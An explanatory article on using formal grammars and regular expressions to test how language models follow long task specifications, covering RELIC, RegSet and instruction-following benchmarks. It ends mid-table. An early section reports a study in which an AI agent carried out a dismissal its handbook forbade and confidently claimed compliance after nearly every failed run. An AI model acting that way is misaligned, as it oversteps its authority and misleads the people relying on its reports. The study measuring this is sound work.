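# Formal grammars as a test of how language models follow complex task specifications

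## Formal grammars and written task specifications

A formal grammar is a finite set of exact rules that determines which strings of symbols belong to a language. Linguists and computer scientists have used grammars since the 1950s to describe sentences and programming languages. More recently, some researchers have put newly made grammars into the prompts of large language models and asked the models to apply the rules. They treat the results as a sign of how well a model can follow a long task specification, which is a description in the prompt of what to do.

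Instruction following means carrying out a task from its specification. *What Makes Instruction Learning Hard?* (Finlayson, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with learning from examples. A model can learn to sort product reviews into positive and negative by training on thousands of labelled reviews, or it can follow the instruction "Tell me whether this review is positive" without having seen any labelled reviews. A model works zero-shot when it has only the specification, with no worked examples and no training on that task.

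### The problem of checking

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, models that act through tools such as email and calendars, on 65 office tasks. Each task is governed by a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, whose rules depend on one another. A procedure in section 12, for example, may depend on an authority from section 4, a template from section 18 and a deadline from section 9. In one task, the handbook allows only two named people to authorise a dismissal, but the inbox contains an order to dismiss someone from a vice-president who is neither of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. As of July 2026, the best of thirty model configurations met all the requirements in 36.2% of trials. At the end of nearly every failed run, the agent confidently reported that it had followed the handbook.

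So the model's own account is not a reliable way to tell whether it followed its instructions. The researchers could check this because domain experts had drafted 824 criteria across the 65 tasks, each with a small program to inspect the files, mailboxes and calendars afterwards. That took a lot of skilled labour, and few people who write a long prompt will do anything like it.

An earlier remedy was to use only instructions that are easy to check. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) objected that human graders are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, that a model acting as grader may be wrong, and that an instruction like "write with a funny tone" has no clear standard. Their test, IFEval, uses 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as using no commas, writing at least a given number of words, answering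 entirely in capitals or finishing with an exact phrase. They made 541 prompts by appending one to three of these instructions to ordinary requests, removing illogical combinations, having a model rephrase the results and then editing them by hand.

Even checks this simple can fail in edge cases. If a model must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type make an exact match fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a loose score alongside the strict one. The loose score passes a response if it would comply after the program removes formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. However, it can wrongly pass an answer that exceeds a word limit, because removing a line may bring the answer under the limit.

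The more serious limitation is that IFEval's instructions are mostly unrelated. A program can check for commas without knowing the word limit, and a model can obey either rule while ignoring the other. Adding more instructions of this kind does not change that. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), five models wrote short essays under 10 to 160 checkable rules at once. The share of perfect responses fell as the number of rules grew, but all except five of the rules named words to include or avoid. The experiment therefore measures how many separate rules a model can follow at once. Someone using a handbook must also find the rule that applies, follow its reference to another rule, and combine the two.

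Mao and Chen (2026) test nested requirements in *IFHierBench*. They note that leading models already score above 80% on IFEval, and they found that 67.8% of 606 real prompt templates that prescribe an output format nest one requirement inside another. A prompt might ask for a report with an executive summary, which must have a highlights section, which must be one sentence mentioning "YoY" (year over year). A checker that searches the whole response for "YoY" would pass it even if the summary were missing, so IFHierBench's checker locates the right section first. GPT-5.5 satisfied every constraint in 86.7% of prompts without nesting and in 35.3% of prompts with three levels of nesting.

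Nesting probably explains only part of that drop. GPT-5.5 satisfied 95.2% of individual constraints without nesting, 59.8% at one level and 66.9% at three. The first level clearly lowers accuracy, but after that, the falling share of perfect responses may mostly reflect deeper prompts having more constraints to satisfy at once. Four of the five constraint types that models failed most often also involve counting characters, words, sentences or paragraphs, which has little to do with how the parts of the specification relate to each other.

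A formal grammar can specify a complex task without word counts or formatting requirements. It can contain hundreds of rules that refer to one another, and a program can check whether any string obeys them. In *RELIC* (Recognition of Languages In-Context, journal version published July 2026), Petty, Hu and colleagues therefore use grammars as a formal analogue of instruction following, an idea they credit to Finlayson and colleagues.

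### Strings, rules and derivations

*Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* (Fitch and Friederici, 2012) sets out the basic vocabulary without much mathematics. An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and a formal language is a precisely defined set of such strings. If the alphabet is the digits 0 to 9, then 135 is a string over it and 1.35 is not, because the alphabet has no decimal point. These definitions don't involve meaning, so a grammar can admit "cat" and exclude "katze" without connecting "cat" with an animal.

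One can define a small language by listing its strings. For an infinite language no list will ever be complete, and the only hope is a finite set of rules that produces the strings, which is what a grammar is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, define a context-free grammar by four things:

- a set Σ of terminal symbols, which make up the finished strings;
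- a set N of nonterminal symbols, which stand for groups of symbols and must all disappear before a string is finished;
- a set R of production rules of the form A → β, where A is a single nonterminal and β is a sequence of terminals and nonterminals;
- a start symbol S, which is one of the nonterminals.

A production rule permits a replacement: wherever A occurs, one may write β instead. Petty and colleagues illustrate their test with this grammar, in which the terminals are arbitrary tokens such as t43:

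```
S -> A B

A -> C D        C -> t43        D -> t51

B -> E F        E -> t66        F -> t72
```

Its size, meaning its number of production rules, is seven. To show that it generates the string "t43 t51 t66 t72", begin with S and replace one symbol at a time:

```
S
A B                  using S -> A B
C D B                using A -> C D
t43 D B              using C -> t43
t43 t51 B            using D -> t51
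t43 t51 E F          using B -> E F
t43 t51 t66 F        using E -> t66
t43 t51 t66 t72      using F -> t72
```

This sequence of replacements is a derivation. In symbols, if A → β is a rule, then αAγ ⇒ αβγ, where α and γ are whatever happens to stand on either side of A. Writing ⇒* for any number of such steps, and Σ* for the set of all strings of terminals, the language of a grammar G is

L(G) = { w ∈ Σ* : S ⇒* w }.

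The string "t51 t43 t66 t72" has the same four tokens with the first two swapped. The only rule that produces t51 is D → t51, and the only rule that introduces a D is A → C D, which puts a C directly to its left. C can only become t43, so every t51 must have a t43 immediately before it. In this string t51 comes first, so no derivation exists. Researchers call a string positive if the grammar generates it and negative if it does not.

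Each nonterminal in this grammar has exactly one rule, so the language contains only the string derived above. Adding A → D C as an eighth rule would make the swapped string positive too, and anyone deriving a string might have to try both ways of replacing A. If the eighth rule were A → C A instead, it could be applied repeatedly, so strings could begin with one or more t43s and the language would be infinite.

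A parse tree records which rule produced which part of a string, without recording the order of the steps:

```
           S
        /     \
      A         B
     / \       / \
    C   D     E   F
    |   |     |   |
   t43 t51   t66 t72
```

Replacing B before A would give a different derivation but the same tree. Some grammars also allow several trees for one string. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, Groucho Marx's "I shot an elephant in my pajamas", the phrase "in my pajamas" can attach to the shooting or to the elephant. The attachment changes the sentence's meaning but doesn't affect whether the string is in the language, since a string needs only one tree to belong.

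Jurafsky and Martin point out that strictly dividing strings into those that belong to a language and those that don't is only a very simplified model of natural languages, where whether a sentence belongs often depends on the context. The strict division is convenient for a test because it leaves no borderline answers.

### Regular, context-free and context-sensitive languages

The linguist Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into nested classes by the form their rules may take. Each class corresponds to a kind of abstract machine that can recognise its languages, and the machines differ in how much memory they have and how they can use it.

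A machine can recognize the strings of a regular language with a fixed amount of memory. For example, to recognize strings of a's whose length is even (the empty string, aa, aaaa and so on), it only has to keep track of whether the count so far is even or odd. People usually specify regular languages with regular expressions, the patterns familiar from text search. The expression for this language is (aa)\*, where the star means "zero or more times". *One model for the learning of language* gives a run of English adjectives, as in "The adorable, friendly, young monkey", as a pattern of the same kind. The instructions Finlayson and colleagues gave their model were regular expressions over the letters a and b.

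Context-free languages allow nesting. The rules S → ( S ), S → S S and S → ε, where ε is the empty string, generate all properly matched sequences of round brackets, including (()()), and exclude (() and )(. No regular expression can do this, because regular expressions are equivalent to machines with a fixed number of internal states. Given enough opening brackets, such a machine returns to an earlier state and can no longer distinguish the two different numbers of brackets that led to it. Adding a stack solves this problem. A stack is a memory that gives back only the most recent item, which Fitch and Friederici compare to a stack of trays in a cafeteria. The machine adds an item for each opening bracket and removes one for each closing bracket. These languages are called context-free because each rule replaces a single symbol regardless of what surrounds it.

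In a context-sensitive grammar, a rule can depend on the symbols next to the one it rewrites. The rule bB → bb, for example, turns B into b only when a b stands directly before it. Such grammars can generate the language aⁿbⁿcⁿ, which contains abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on, with equal numbers of each letter. A single stack is not enough to recognise this language because, roughly, matching the b's against the a's empties the stack before the c's arrive. The hierarchy has one broader class, which contains every language that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general computer, can recognise.

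Petty and colleagues chose context-free grammars because they capture much of the nested structure of programming and natural languages. But macros in C are not context-free, and Fitch and Friederici report that most researchers in the field now place human languages slightly above the context-free level.

Each class in this hierarchy contains the ones below it, so every regular language is also context-free. The grammar with t43 and t51 has the form of a context-free grammar, but its language is regular because it has only one member, and every finite language is regular. A low position in the hierarchy does not make a task easy. Fitch and Friederici observe that the Manhattan phone book is a finite list, which even the weakest machines in the hierarchy can handle, but no human could memorise it.

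### Recognition, generation and translation

A researcher who has a grammar can set a model at least three different tasks with it.

Recognition means deciding whether a given string belongs to the language. RELIC tests this with a prompt that contains the rules and one string, and the model must end its response with "Yes" or "No". A program can mark the answers, but guessing gets half of them right if positive and negative strings are equally common.

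In generation, the model has to write its own string that the grammar allows. Guessing helps much less here, but a model could give the same short valid string every time unless the task also says what the string should contain. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the word "generate" can be confusing. Linguists say that a grammar generates a string if a derivation of it exists, even if nobody has written the string down, whereas a language model generates text by actually producing it.

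Translation requires two grammars whose rules come in pairs. Suppose the second grammar is the same as the running example, except that its partner for A → C D is A → D C. Translating "t43 t51 t66 t72" means finding its derivation and repeating it with each rule's partner. The result is "t51 t43 t66 t72", which the first grammar rejects. The model has to work out the structure of the source string and write a correct target string, and it is very unlikely to succeed by guessing unless the strings are very short.

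In all three tasks, a model may write a chain of thought, the reasoning text that comes before its final answer. Petty and colleagues let models use any reasoning strategy but give them no sample strings with the answers attached. They left these out because a model given a few positive and negative strings might do better than chance by detecting which tokens tend to appear side by side in the positive ones, without applying the rules.

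## How a grammar works as a set of instructions

To say that a grammar can stand in for a set of instructions, one needs a definition of instruction following that covers both. Finlayson and colleagues provide one. They start with an instruction language R, which can be any language for describing tasks, and a set of tasks T = {t₁, …, tₘ}. Each task tⱼ has a description rⱼ, written in R, and a set of input-output pairs:

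Dⱼ = { (xⱼᵢ, yⱼᵢ) : 1 ≤ i ≤ Nⱼ }

Here xⱼᵢ is the i-th input for the task and yⱼᵢ is its correct output. In the product-review example, R is English, rⱼ is the one-sentence instruction, each x is a review, and each y is "positive" or "negative". A model can follow instructions in R if it can produce yⱼᵢ from rⱼ and xⱼᵢ on a task it has never seen, without using any pairs from Dⱼ.

In Finlayson and colleagues' experiment, R is the set of regular expressions over the letters a and b, and each task is to decide whether a string matches a given expression. During training, the model might see the expression a\*b (zero or more a's, then one b) with the string aab, labelled true, and the string aaa, labelled false. In the test it might get (a\*b)\* with the string aabab. The answer is true, because aab and ab both match a\*b and the outer star allows any number of such pieces. The model has seen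 no labelled strings for this expression, but it has seen stars and letters in other combinations. Finlayson and colleagues call this kind of training "instruction learning", and point out that it is feasible because a model can learn the pieces of R separately and then encounter them in new combinations.

The same notation describes other ways of using a model. If the description is empty, the model has only examples to learn from, as in most traditional machine learning. In zero-shot prompting, the example sets are empty, so the model must already understand R. RELIC uses zero-shot prompting, with context-free grammars as the descriptions. It would have revealed little in 2022, when GPT-3 did no better than random guessing on Finlayson and colleagues' regular expressions.

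One can draw the line between instruction and input in different places. Finlayson and colleagues point this out about SCAN, an older dataset in which a model converts commands like "jump twice" into a sequence of steps. One can treat SCAN as a single task with thousands of inputs, or treat every command as a separate instruction with no input. RELIC's prompt has the same ambiguity. It opens with an English paragraph instructing the model to decide whether the grammar generates the string. The analogy between a grammar and a set of instructions requires the grammar to be the instruction and the string to be the input. But one could also treat the English paragraph as the instruction, and both the grammar and the string as input. Then every question in RELIC is the same task, and a model that knows a parsing algorithm from textbooks is just running it on new data.

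Petty and colleagues concede part of this. They write that models have quite possibly seen context-free recognition and its solutions in training, so success would show only that a model can apply a known solution to a new case. "Follow this handbook" is also a single instruction with a long document as its input, so the ambiguity doesn't invalidate the analogy. But unlike context-free recognition, following a handbook has no textbook algorithm, so a high score on RELIC could come from a method that is no use elsewhere.

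### The running grammar in English

Finlayson and colleagues remark that anyone could convert their regular expressions into equivalent English, if rather cumbersome English. The same is true of context-free grammars. The seven rules of the running example become:

1. A valid message consists of an A followed immediately by a B.
2. An A consists of a C followed immediately by a D.
3. A B consists of an E followed immediately by an F.
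4. A C is the word "t43".
5. A D is the word "t51".
6. An E is the word "t66".
7. An F is the word "t72".

The model then has to say whether "t51 t43 t66 t72" is a valid message. With more familiar names this could be part of an office style guide: a letter consists of a heading and a body, a heading consists of a reference number and a date, and a letter that puts the date before the reference number is wrong. The parts correspond as follows:

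| Grammar | Formalism | Written specification |
|---|---|---|
| All the rules together | Description rⱼ | The handbook or long prompt |
| One production rule | Part of rⱼ | One instruction |
| A string | Input xⱼᵢ | A document to check |
| Whether the string is in the language | Output yⱼᵢ | Whether the document complies |

The last two rows show one limit of the analogy. A model doing recognition is like an inspector checking someone else's letter, but most people who write long prompts want the model to write the letter. Generation and translation are closer to this use.

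Production rules also differ from ordinary instructions in that they are permissions, so adding a rule can only add strings to the language. An additional ordinary instruction, such as "use no commas", usually rules out some responses that were acceptable before. A grammar still excludes any string that has no derivation, but whether a derivation exists depends on the whole list of rules. Instruction 2 above is correct only because the grammar has no other rule for A. If it also had A → D C, the instruction would have to be "An A consists of a C and a D, in either order". A model can therefore accept a string after finding one derivation, but to reject a string properly, it has to establish that no combination of rules would produce it.

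### The argument in premises

Petty and colleagues don't number their reasons for using grammars, but the reasons amount to this argument:

1. Deciding whether a grammar generates a string makes the same demands on a model as following a long written specification.
2. Researchers can adjust the difficulty, by changing the size of the grammar and the length of the string.
3. A program can sample new grammars and strings for every test, so models cannot have memorised the answers.
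4. A parser can check every answer exactly.
5. Therefore, a model's scores on newly sampled grammars are informative about how well it follows long written specifications.

Premises 2 to 4 are also true of long multiplication. A researcher can make the numbers longer, draw new ones each time and check the answers with a calculator, but few people would take a multiplication score as evidence of how well a model follows a handbook. The argument depends mostly on premise 1, because only that premise connects the test to instructions.

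Even if premise 1 is true, the conclusion does not follow from it, because models can fail for different reasons at two tasks that make the same demands. If models fail on grammars because the search becomes too long, and fail on handbooks because they overlook a rule, then a grammar score will predict little about performance on handbooks. The shared demands have to be the ones that models find difficult in both settings.

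### What the rules demand of a model

Petty and colleagues name several demands that recognition makes. One of the strings in RELIC, "t30 t24 t24 t23 t4", is short enough to show all of them. These are some of the rules that bear on it:

```
S -> NT5 NT2

NT5 -> NT0 NT5      NT5 -> t23

NT0 -> t30          NT0 -> t24

NT2 -> t4           NT2 -> t23          NT2 -> t30
```

The model has to retrieve rules that depend on other rules. To finish expanding S, it needs the rules for NT5 and NT2, and one of the rules for NT5 also requires a rule for NT0. The model also has to combine these rules. NT5 appears on both sides of NT5 → NT0 NT5, so the model can apply it repeatedly. The derivation uses it three times in a row to produce "t30 t24 t24" before NT5 → t23 ends the sequence.

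The order of the rules in the prompt doesn't help a model find the next one it needs. In Petty and colleagues' sample prompt, the first line is S → NT97 NT1 and the next is a rule for NT180, so a model that needs a rule for NT97 has to look elsewhere in the list. The order in which a derivation uses the rules also varies from string to string.

Finally, applying the grammar to a string requires a search, because the rule for S splits the string into a part from NT5 and a part from NT2 but does not fix where the split falls. A string of five tokens has four possible splits. Under the rules above, NT5 cannot produce "t30", "t30 t24" or "t30 t24 t24", because any string it produces must end in a token that it can produce directly, and none of these does. Only the split before the last token works. Looking at single tokens doesn't settle much, since both NT0 and NT2 can produce t30. The search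 is harder for longer strings, since a string of 50 tokens has 49 possible places for the first split alone, and each part needs splitting again.

In the simplest tests of how models use long prompts, often called needle-in-a-haystack tests, the model only has to find one piece of information in a long text that is nearly all irrelevant. Researchers have since made harder versions that require several steps, such as Michelangelo, in which a model might have to apply a series of changes to a list. Petty and colleagues object that most of the text in Michelangelo is still irrelevant and that a model can solve the task in one pass, from start to finish. RELIC's prompts are short by comparison, with at most a few hundred rules and a string of up to 50 symbols, but any of the rules might matter. Petty and colleagues say the difficulty comes from the density of relevant information as well as the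 length of the prompt.

Petty and colleagues argue from the structure of the task, not from a survey of real prompts, so they don't measure how often ordinary instructions work like a grammar. In their everyday example, a user gives a model a credit card statement and asks whether spending in 2025 was above the average for the past three years. The model has to find many entries and combine them in the right order, but it doesn't have to search for a procedure, because the question more or less dictates one. Handbooks with cross-references between sections are closer to a grammar, and so are the nested output formats that Mao and Chen found in about two thirds of the templates they examined.

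The analogy therefore looks good for retrieving and combining rules, but weaker for search. People who write handbooks usually try to make it clear which rule applies, so an office task will rarely require a model to try dozens of combinations to find the one that works. A model might fail RELIC through search alone and still follow handbooks well, and another could do well on RELIC but follow handbooks badly. For example, GPT-5.5 carried out a dismissal that the handbook did not allow. Checking the rule required no search, only seeing whether the vice-president was one of two named people. But the model also had an email in which a senior person pressed for the dismissal, and a grammar contains no pressure of that kind.

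### Why the prompt contains no examples

Petty and colleagues leave labelled strings out of the prompt so that a model cannot rely on patterns in them instead of the rules. If the prompt for the running grammar marked "t43 t51 t66 t72" as valid and "t51 t43 t66 t72" as invalid, a model could classify many other strings correctly by checking whether they begin with t43.

This kind of shortcut can be very effective. *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tested models on languages defined by finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states that recognise regular languages. The sampled automata had three states and three symbols. For each problem, the model received 30 accepted strings of ten symbols and the first five symbols of another, which it had to complete so that the automaton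 would accept it.

Gupta and colleagues also wrote a simple program that looks for the last five symbols in the examples, or fewer if it finds no match, and copies whatever most often came next. It has no representation of the automaton's states, but its completions were correct 91.7% of the time, against 53.3% for random ones. If a test supplies both rules and examples, some of a high score could come from this sort of matching. (Three-state automata are much simpler than RELIC's grammars, so the benefit there might be smaller.)

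Models that receive both grammatical explanations and examples sometimes rely on the examples. Earlier researchers reported that a model could learn to translate Kalamang, a language with almost no presence in training data, from a grammar book in its prompt. The book contains explanations of the grammar and more than 1,000 translated examples. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) measured the effects of the two separately. Adding the explanations to the translated sentences raised scores by 0.7 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered them by 0.3 for translation into English, on a scale that measures overlap with a reference translation. Removing the translated sentences lowered scores by up to 8 points. The model's success with the book was therefore poor evidence that it could apply the book's rules.

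The reliance can shift the other way after training. *Watch and Learn* (2026) trained a model to pick up rules from demonstrations with images. The training raised scores by about 12 points when the prompts also stated the rule and by 17 or more when they did not. Shuffling the answers in the demonstrations also affected the model less when the rule was stated. The researchers hid the rules because they wanted to teach the model to learn from examples, whereas Petty and colleagues hide the examples to measure the use of rules.

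### Being told the rules and inferring them

Many studies of language models and formal languages give the model example strings and have it infer the rules. In the notation of Finlayson and colleagues, the instruction rⱼ is empty and the set of examples Dⱼ is not. These studies test a different ability from RELIC, which gives the model the rules and tests whether it can apply them.

When Gupta and colleagues had models complete strings without a description of the rule, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 82.8%, well below their copying program. They also tried an easier format in which a 0 or 1 after each symbol shows whether the automaton would accept the string so far. The model is given 30 symbols and the first 29 outputs, and has to predict the last output. GPT-5, reasoning step by step, got 83.6% right, and 96.7% when the prompt added that a three-state automaton had produced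 the outputs. A program that tries every possible automaton scored about the same, 96.4%, and fell short of 100% because 29 outputs don't always determine the answer. GPT-5 did just as well when the prompt described the automaton as a house with red and green rooms connected by portals.

The added text described the kind of rule to look for, but GPT-5 still had to infer the particular automaton from the outputs. Much of GPT-5's trouble seems to have been recognising what sort of problem it faced. The added text didn't help GPT-4o, which scored 67.8% with step-by-step reasoning whether or not the prompt mentioned the automaton. On completing strings, the same information didn't improve GPT-5's score, while the version with the rooms raised it to 87.5%. Each of these figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 comes from only 30 automata.

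In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) compared two ways for a model to learn a context-free language from valid strings alone: fine-tuning, which uses the strings to change the model's parameters, and in-context learning, which puts them in the prompt. They tested whether the model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to invalid strings that differed from valid ones by a single edit. They summarised the results as a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

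Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 open models with up to 13 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all of them scored above 0.99. When the models were instead given up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores for model families ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules before testing, fine-tuning and prompting worked about equally well, and both worked well only on the language closest to the original.

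In-context learning also depended on the language's tokens. Replacing them affected scores more than changing the grammar did, and the models did worst with tokens they had barely seen in their original training. A token in a formal language is only a label, so a model that had worked out the rules should do equally well with any tokens. RELIC's labels, such as t43, are also arbitrary. Ghosh and colleagues never gave the models any rules, so their study does not show whether labels matter as much when the rules are in the prompt.

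The studies differ in what they give the model about the language in question:

| Study | Description | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues | A regular expression | None for that expression; labelled strings for others in training |
| Petty and colleagues | Every rule of the grammar | None |
| Gupta and colleagues, basic prompts | None | 30 accepted strings, or 29 outputs |
| Gupta and colleagues, added explanation | The kind of automaton | The same |
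| Ghosh and colleagues | None | Valid strings, in training or in the prompt |

A low score in the last three rows may mean that a model failed to discover the rule. This can't explain a low score on RELIC, because the prompt contains the whole grammar. The model can still misread the rules, lose track of them or stop applying them.

### From instruction following to complex reasoning

The first version of Petty and colleagues' paper, from June 2025, was titled *RELIC: Evaluating Compositional Instruction Following via Language Recognition*, and they kept that title for the NeurIPS conference that year. In the abstract, they call the grammar's production rules instructions and report that as the task gets harder, models switch from following complex instructions to relying on shallow heuristics.

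The 2026 journal version is titled *RELIC: Evaluating Complex Reasoning via the Recognition of Languages In-Context*. The word "instruction" does not appear in its abstract, where Petty and colleagues write about retrieving and composing "pieces of in-context information" and describe the models as moving from algorithmic solutions to guessing. In the body of the article, they still call RELIC a "formal analogue" of two less precise abilities, following instructions and translating into an unfamiliar language from a description of it. They also still say that a prompt with examples would not strictly test the ability "to follow in-context instructions".

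The test stayed the same, but how directly its scores bear on instruction following changed. The OpenAI models' answers in the journal version date from 14 April to 1 May 2025, before the first version came out. If production rules are instructions, premise 1 is true almost by definition, and a model that does badly on RELIC is bad at following at least one kind of instruction. If RELIC measures complex reasoning and is only an analogue of instruction following, premise 1 depends on how similar the two abilities are, and it could be false. The journal version compares RELIC results with scores on IFEval and other benchmarks, which is the kind of evidence needed to support premise 1 on this second reading.

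## How the difficulty of a grammar task is set

The argument for using grammars also depends on premise 2, that researchers can adjust the difficulty. Petty and colleagues use only context-free languages and vary grammar size and string length. A researcher could also change the class of language, write different rules for the same language, or pick strings that are harder to judge under the same rules. The choice matters because whatever lowers a model's score should also make a written specification harder to follow.

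Finlayson and colleagues looked for such reasons in 2022, using regular expressions and a model that is tiny by today's standards. They examined properties of the string, of the expression, and of the language the expression describes. The properties of the language stay the same however one writes the expression.

### The RegSet experiment

The expressions in their dataset, RegSet, combine the operators concatenation (ab means an a followed by a b), union (a|b means an a or a b) and the star. Each expression has at most six operators, and each string at most 15 letters. Many expressions describe the same language, so Finlayson and colleagues started with expressions that have no operators, moved on to those with more, and kept an expression only if no earlier one described the same language. Every expression in RegSet therefore uses the fewest operators that can describe its language.

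Finlayson and colleagues trained ByT5-Large, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, on 1,000 expressions with 20 strings each. The model reads text character by character, so it receives "aabbab" as six letters rather than a few arbitrary chunks. Before this training, it did no better than guessing. They then tested it on 500 expressions whose languages did not occur in the training set. Each test expression had about 200 strings on average, half of them positive.

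ByT5's mean accuracy was 97.1%. That sounds close to mastery, but a model that had understood an expression would get every string right. Finlayson and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure, the share of expressions on which the model reaches a given accuracy:

perf@k = (number of expressions with accuracy of at least k%) / (number of expressions)

Perf@90 was 89.6%, and perf@100 was 69.9%. So for about three expressions in ten, the model got at least one string wrong.

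### Star-free languages

One property that Finlayson and colleagues examined is whether a language is star-free. A regular language is star-free if one can describe it using only union, concatenation and complement, where the complement of a language is the set of all strings outside it. The name is a little misleading, since an expression with a star in it can still describe a star-free language. For example, a\* describes the strings that contain no b. A string that does contain a b consists of anything, then b, then anything, and "anything" is the complement of the empty language ∅. Writing the complement as ᶜ, this gives

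a\* = (∅ᶜ b ∅ᶜ)ᶜ

The language (aa)\* has no star-free description, because membership depends on whether the number of a's is even. Roughly, a regular language fails to be star-free when recognising it requires counting in cycles, such as checking whether a count is even or a multiple of three.

Hahn (2019) had already identified these languages as a problem for transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. Hahn argued that as strings get longer, a transformer of fixed size cannot reliably decide whether they contain an even number of 1s, and that it would then also fail on almost every other regular language that is not star-free. A model that writes a chain of thought can keep the running count in its text, so the limit mainly applies to models that answer directly, as ByT5 did.

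### Execution states, traced by hand

The difficulty of a string also depends on the language. Finlayson and colleagues measure it by running the string through the smallest automaton for the language and counting the different states the automaton visits. They call this number the string's execution states.

The expression b|(a|(a|b)b)\* makes a good example, because it had the lowest accuracy of those they list. It looks complicated, but its language is simple. The star allows any sequence of the pieces a, ab and bb. After an a, these pieces can produce any number of b's, but b's at the start of the string can only come in pairs. A string is therefore valid if it begins with an even number of b's, counting zero as even. The single string b is also valid, because of the "b|" at the front. The smallest automaton has six states:

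| State | What the automaton has read | Next letter a | Next letter b | Valid if the string ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| START | Nothing | PASS | ONE | Yes |
| ONE | One b | FAIL | EVEN | Yes |
| EVEN | Two, four, six or more b's (even) | PASS | ODD | Yes |
| ODD | Three, five or more b's (odd) | FAIL | EVEN | No |
| PASS | An even number of b's, an a, then anything | PASS | PASS | Yes |
| FAIL | An odd number of b's, an a, then anything | FAIL | FAIL | No |

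Three strings take these paths:

```
bbba:    START  ONE   EVEN  ODD   FAIL          5 states, invalid
bbbba:   START  ONE   EVEN  ODD   EVEN  PASS    5 states, valid
abba:    START  PASS  PASS  PASS  PASS          2 states, valid
```

The first letter of abba determines whether it matches the expression, whereas bbba, which is equally long, has to be read to the last letter. ByT5's accuracy fell as the number of execution states rose. For this expression, Finlayson and colleagues report accuracy only on strings that visit more than four states, which are the strings that begin with at least three b's and contain an a. Classifying them only requires working out whether the number of b's before the first a is even, but ByT5 was right 34% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

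Finlayson and colleagues suggest that instructions in general are harder to follow when the next step depends on a long history of earlier steps. That seems plausible, but a string of n letters can visit at most n + 1 execution states, so strings that visit many states also tend to be longer. They don't report the effect of the number of states for strings of equal length.

### What predicted ByT5's failures

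The properties of languages and expressions gave these differences in perf@90:

| Easier group | perf@90 | Harder group | perf@90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free language | 91.9 | Not star-free | 71.9 |
| Small language (up to 64 strings) | 95.1 | Large language | 57.5 |
| Up to five operators | 95.2 | Six operators | 80.3 |
| No unseen sub-expressions | 95.9 | Some unseen sub-expressions | 87.5 |

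Many regular languages are infinite, so "size" here means the number of strings up to a maximum length (15 letters in the published version, 14 in the preprint). The harder groups in the first two rows are small. The percentages average out to 89.6 only if about 57 of the 500 test expressions were non-star-free and about 73 had large languages. Some expressions belong to both groups, and Finlayson and colleagues don't report how much size matters among star-free languages alone.

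The value for up to five operators is uncertain. In the preprint, Finlayson and colleagues give 95.2 in a table and 92.9 in a figure caption. The published paper and Finlayson's conference slides have only 95.2, so that is probably the intended value. With either value, operators have a smaller effect than star-freeness or size.

The last row of the table is misleading. A sub-expression is a part of an expression that is itself an expression, as a|b is in (a|b)\*. Earlier researchers had found that models often fail on new combinations of familiar parts, and the eight-point gap looks like more evidence of this. But an expression with more operators has more parts, so it is more likely to contain a new one, and it is also harder for other reasons. When Finlayson and colleagues compared only expressions with the same number of operators, the gap disappeared and even reversed. (They also state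 that 33.4% of the test expressions contained an unseen part. Their scores average to 89.6 only if the share was about 75%.)

If this carried over to ordinary instructions, it would be good news for anyone who writes long prompts, because nearly every long prompt combines familiar instructions in a new way. But RegSet has only two letters and three operators, so it allows few unfamiliar combinations.

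### Are large languages imprecise instructions?

The size of the language had the largest effect. An expression for a small language matches only a few strings, so Finlayson and colleagues regard it as a precise instruction. They conjecture that precise instructions are generally easier for models to follow.

However, a large language can still be precisely defined. The language of b|(a|(a|b)b)\* contains about two thirds of all strings over a and b, but it is always clear whether a string belongs to it. "Write at least 300 words" is also precise, although an enormous number of answers satisfy it. "Write with a funny tone", the example from Zhou and colleagues, is imprecise because people can disagree about whether an answer complies. Every regular expression defines exactly which strings match, so RegSet can't show how models handle imprecise instructions.

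A language's size alone does not determine how hard it is to recognize. A model that can recognize the language containing only aba can also recognize the infinite language of all other strings of a's and b's, by swapping its yes and no answers. The largest language over this alphabet, (a|b)\*, is trivial because every string belongs to it.

A better explanation, from the preprint by Finlayson and colleagues, is that languages become hard when they contain roughly half of all strings, because no trivial pattern then gives most of the answers. If a language consists of eight short strings, a model can reject any long string without reading the expression properly. Half of RegSet's training languages have eight strings or fewer, so for most of them, a larger language is also closer to containing half of all strings.

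Finlayson and colleagues also describe imprecise instructions as ones that a model can carry out correctly in several ways, so it has to make choices and keep track of them. They measured something close to this, which they call "ambiguity", by counting the parts of the expression that the letters read so far might belong to. In a|ab|abb, for example, an opening a might belong to any of the three alternatives. They calculated this count from both ends of the string and took the lower value. Ambiguity did not predict difficulty well, which counts against their conjecture. When a model has to write a valid string instead of judging one, a large language may well be easier, because the model has more valid strings to choose from.

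### Hard RegSet

Finlayson and colleagues then built a harder dataset, Hard RegSet, from the properties that seemed to matter most. Its languages are not star-free and contain more than 64 strings, and each of its strings visits more than four states. They left out the number of operators because its effect was modest. As a trial, they applied the same conditions to their existing test set, which left 785 strings from 16 expressions, with an accuracy of 72.2%. They then generated new training and test sets of the original sizes:

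| Training set | Test set | Mean accuracy | perf@90 | perf@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 97.1 | 89.6 | 69.9 |
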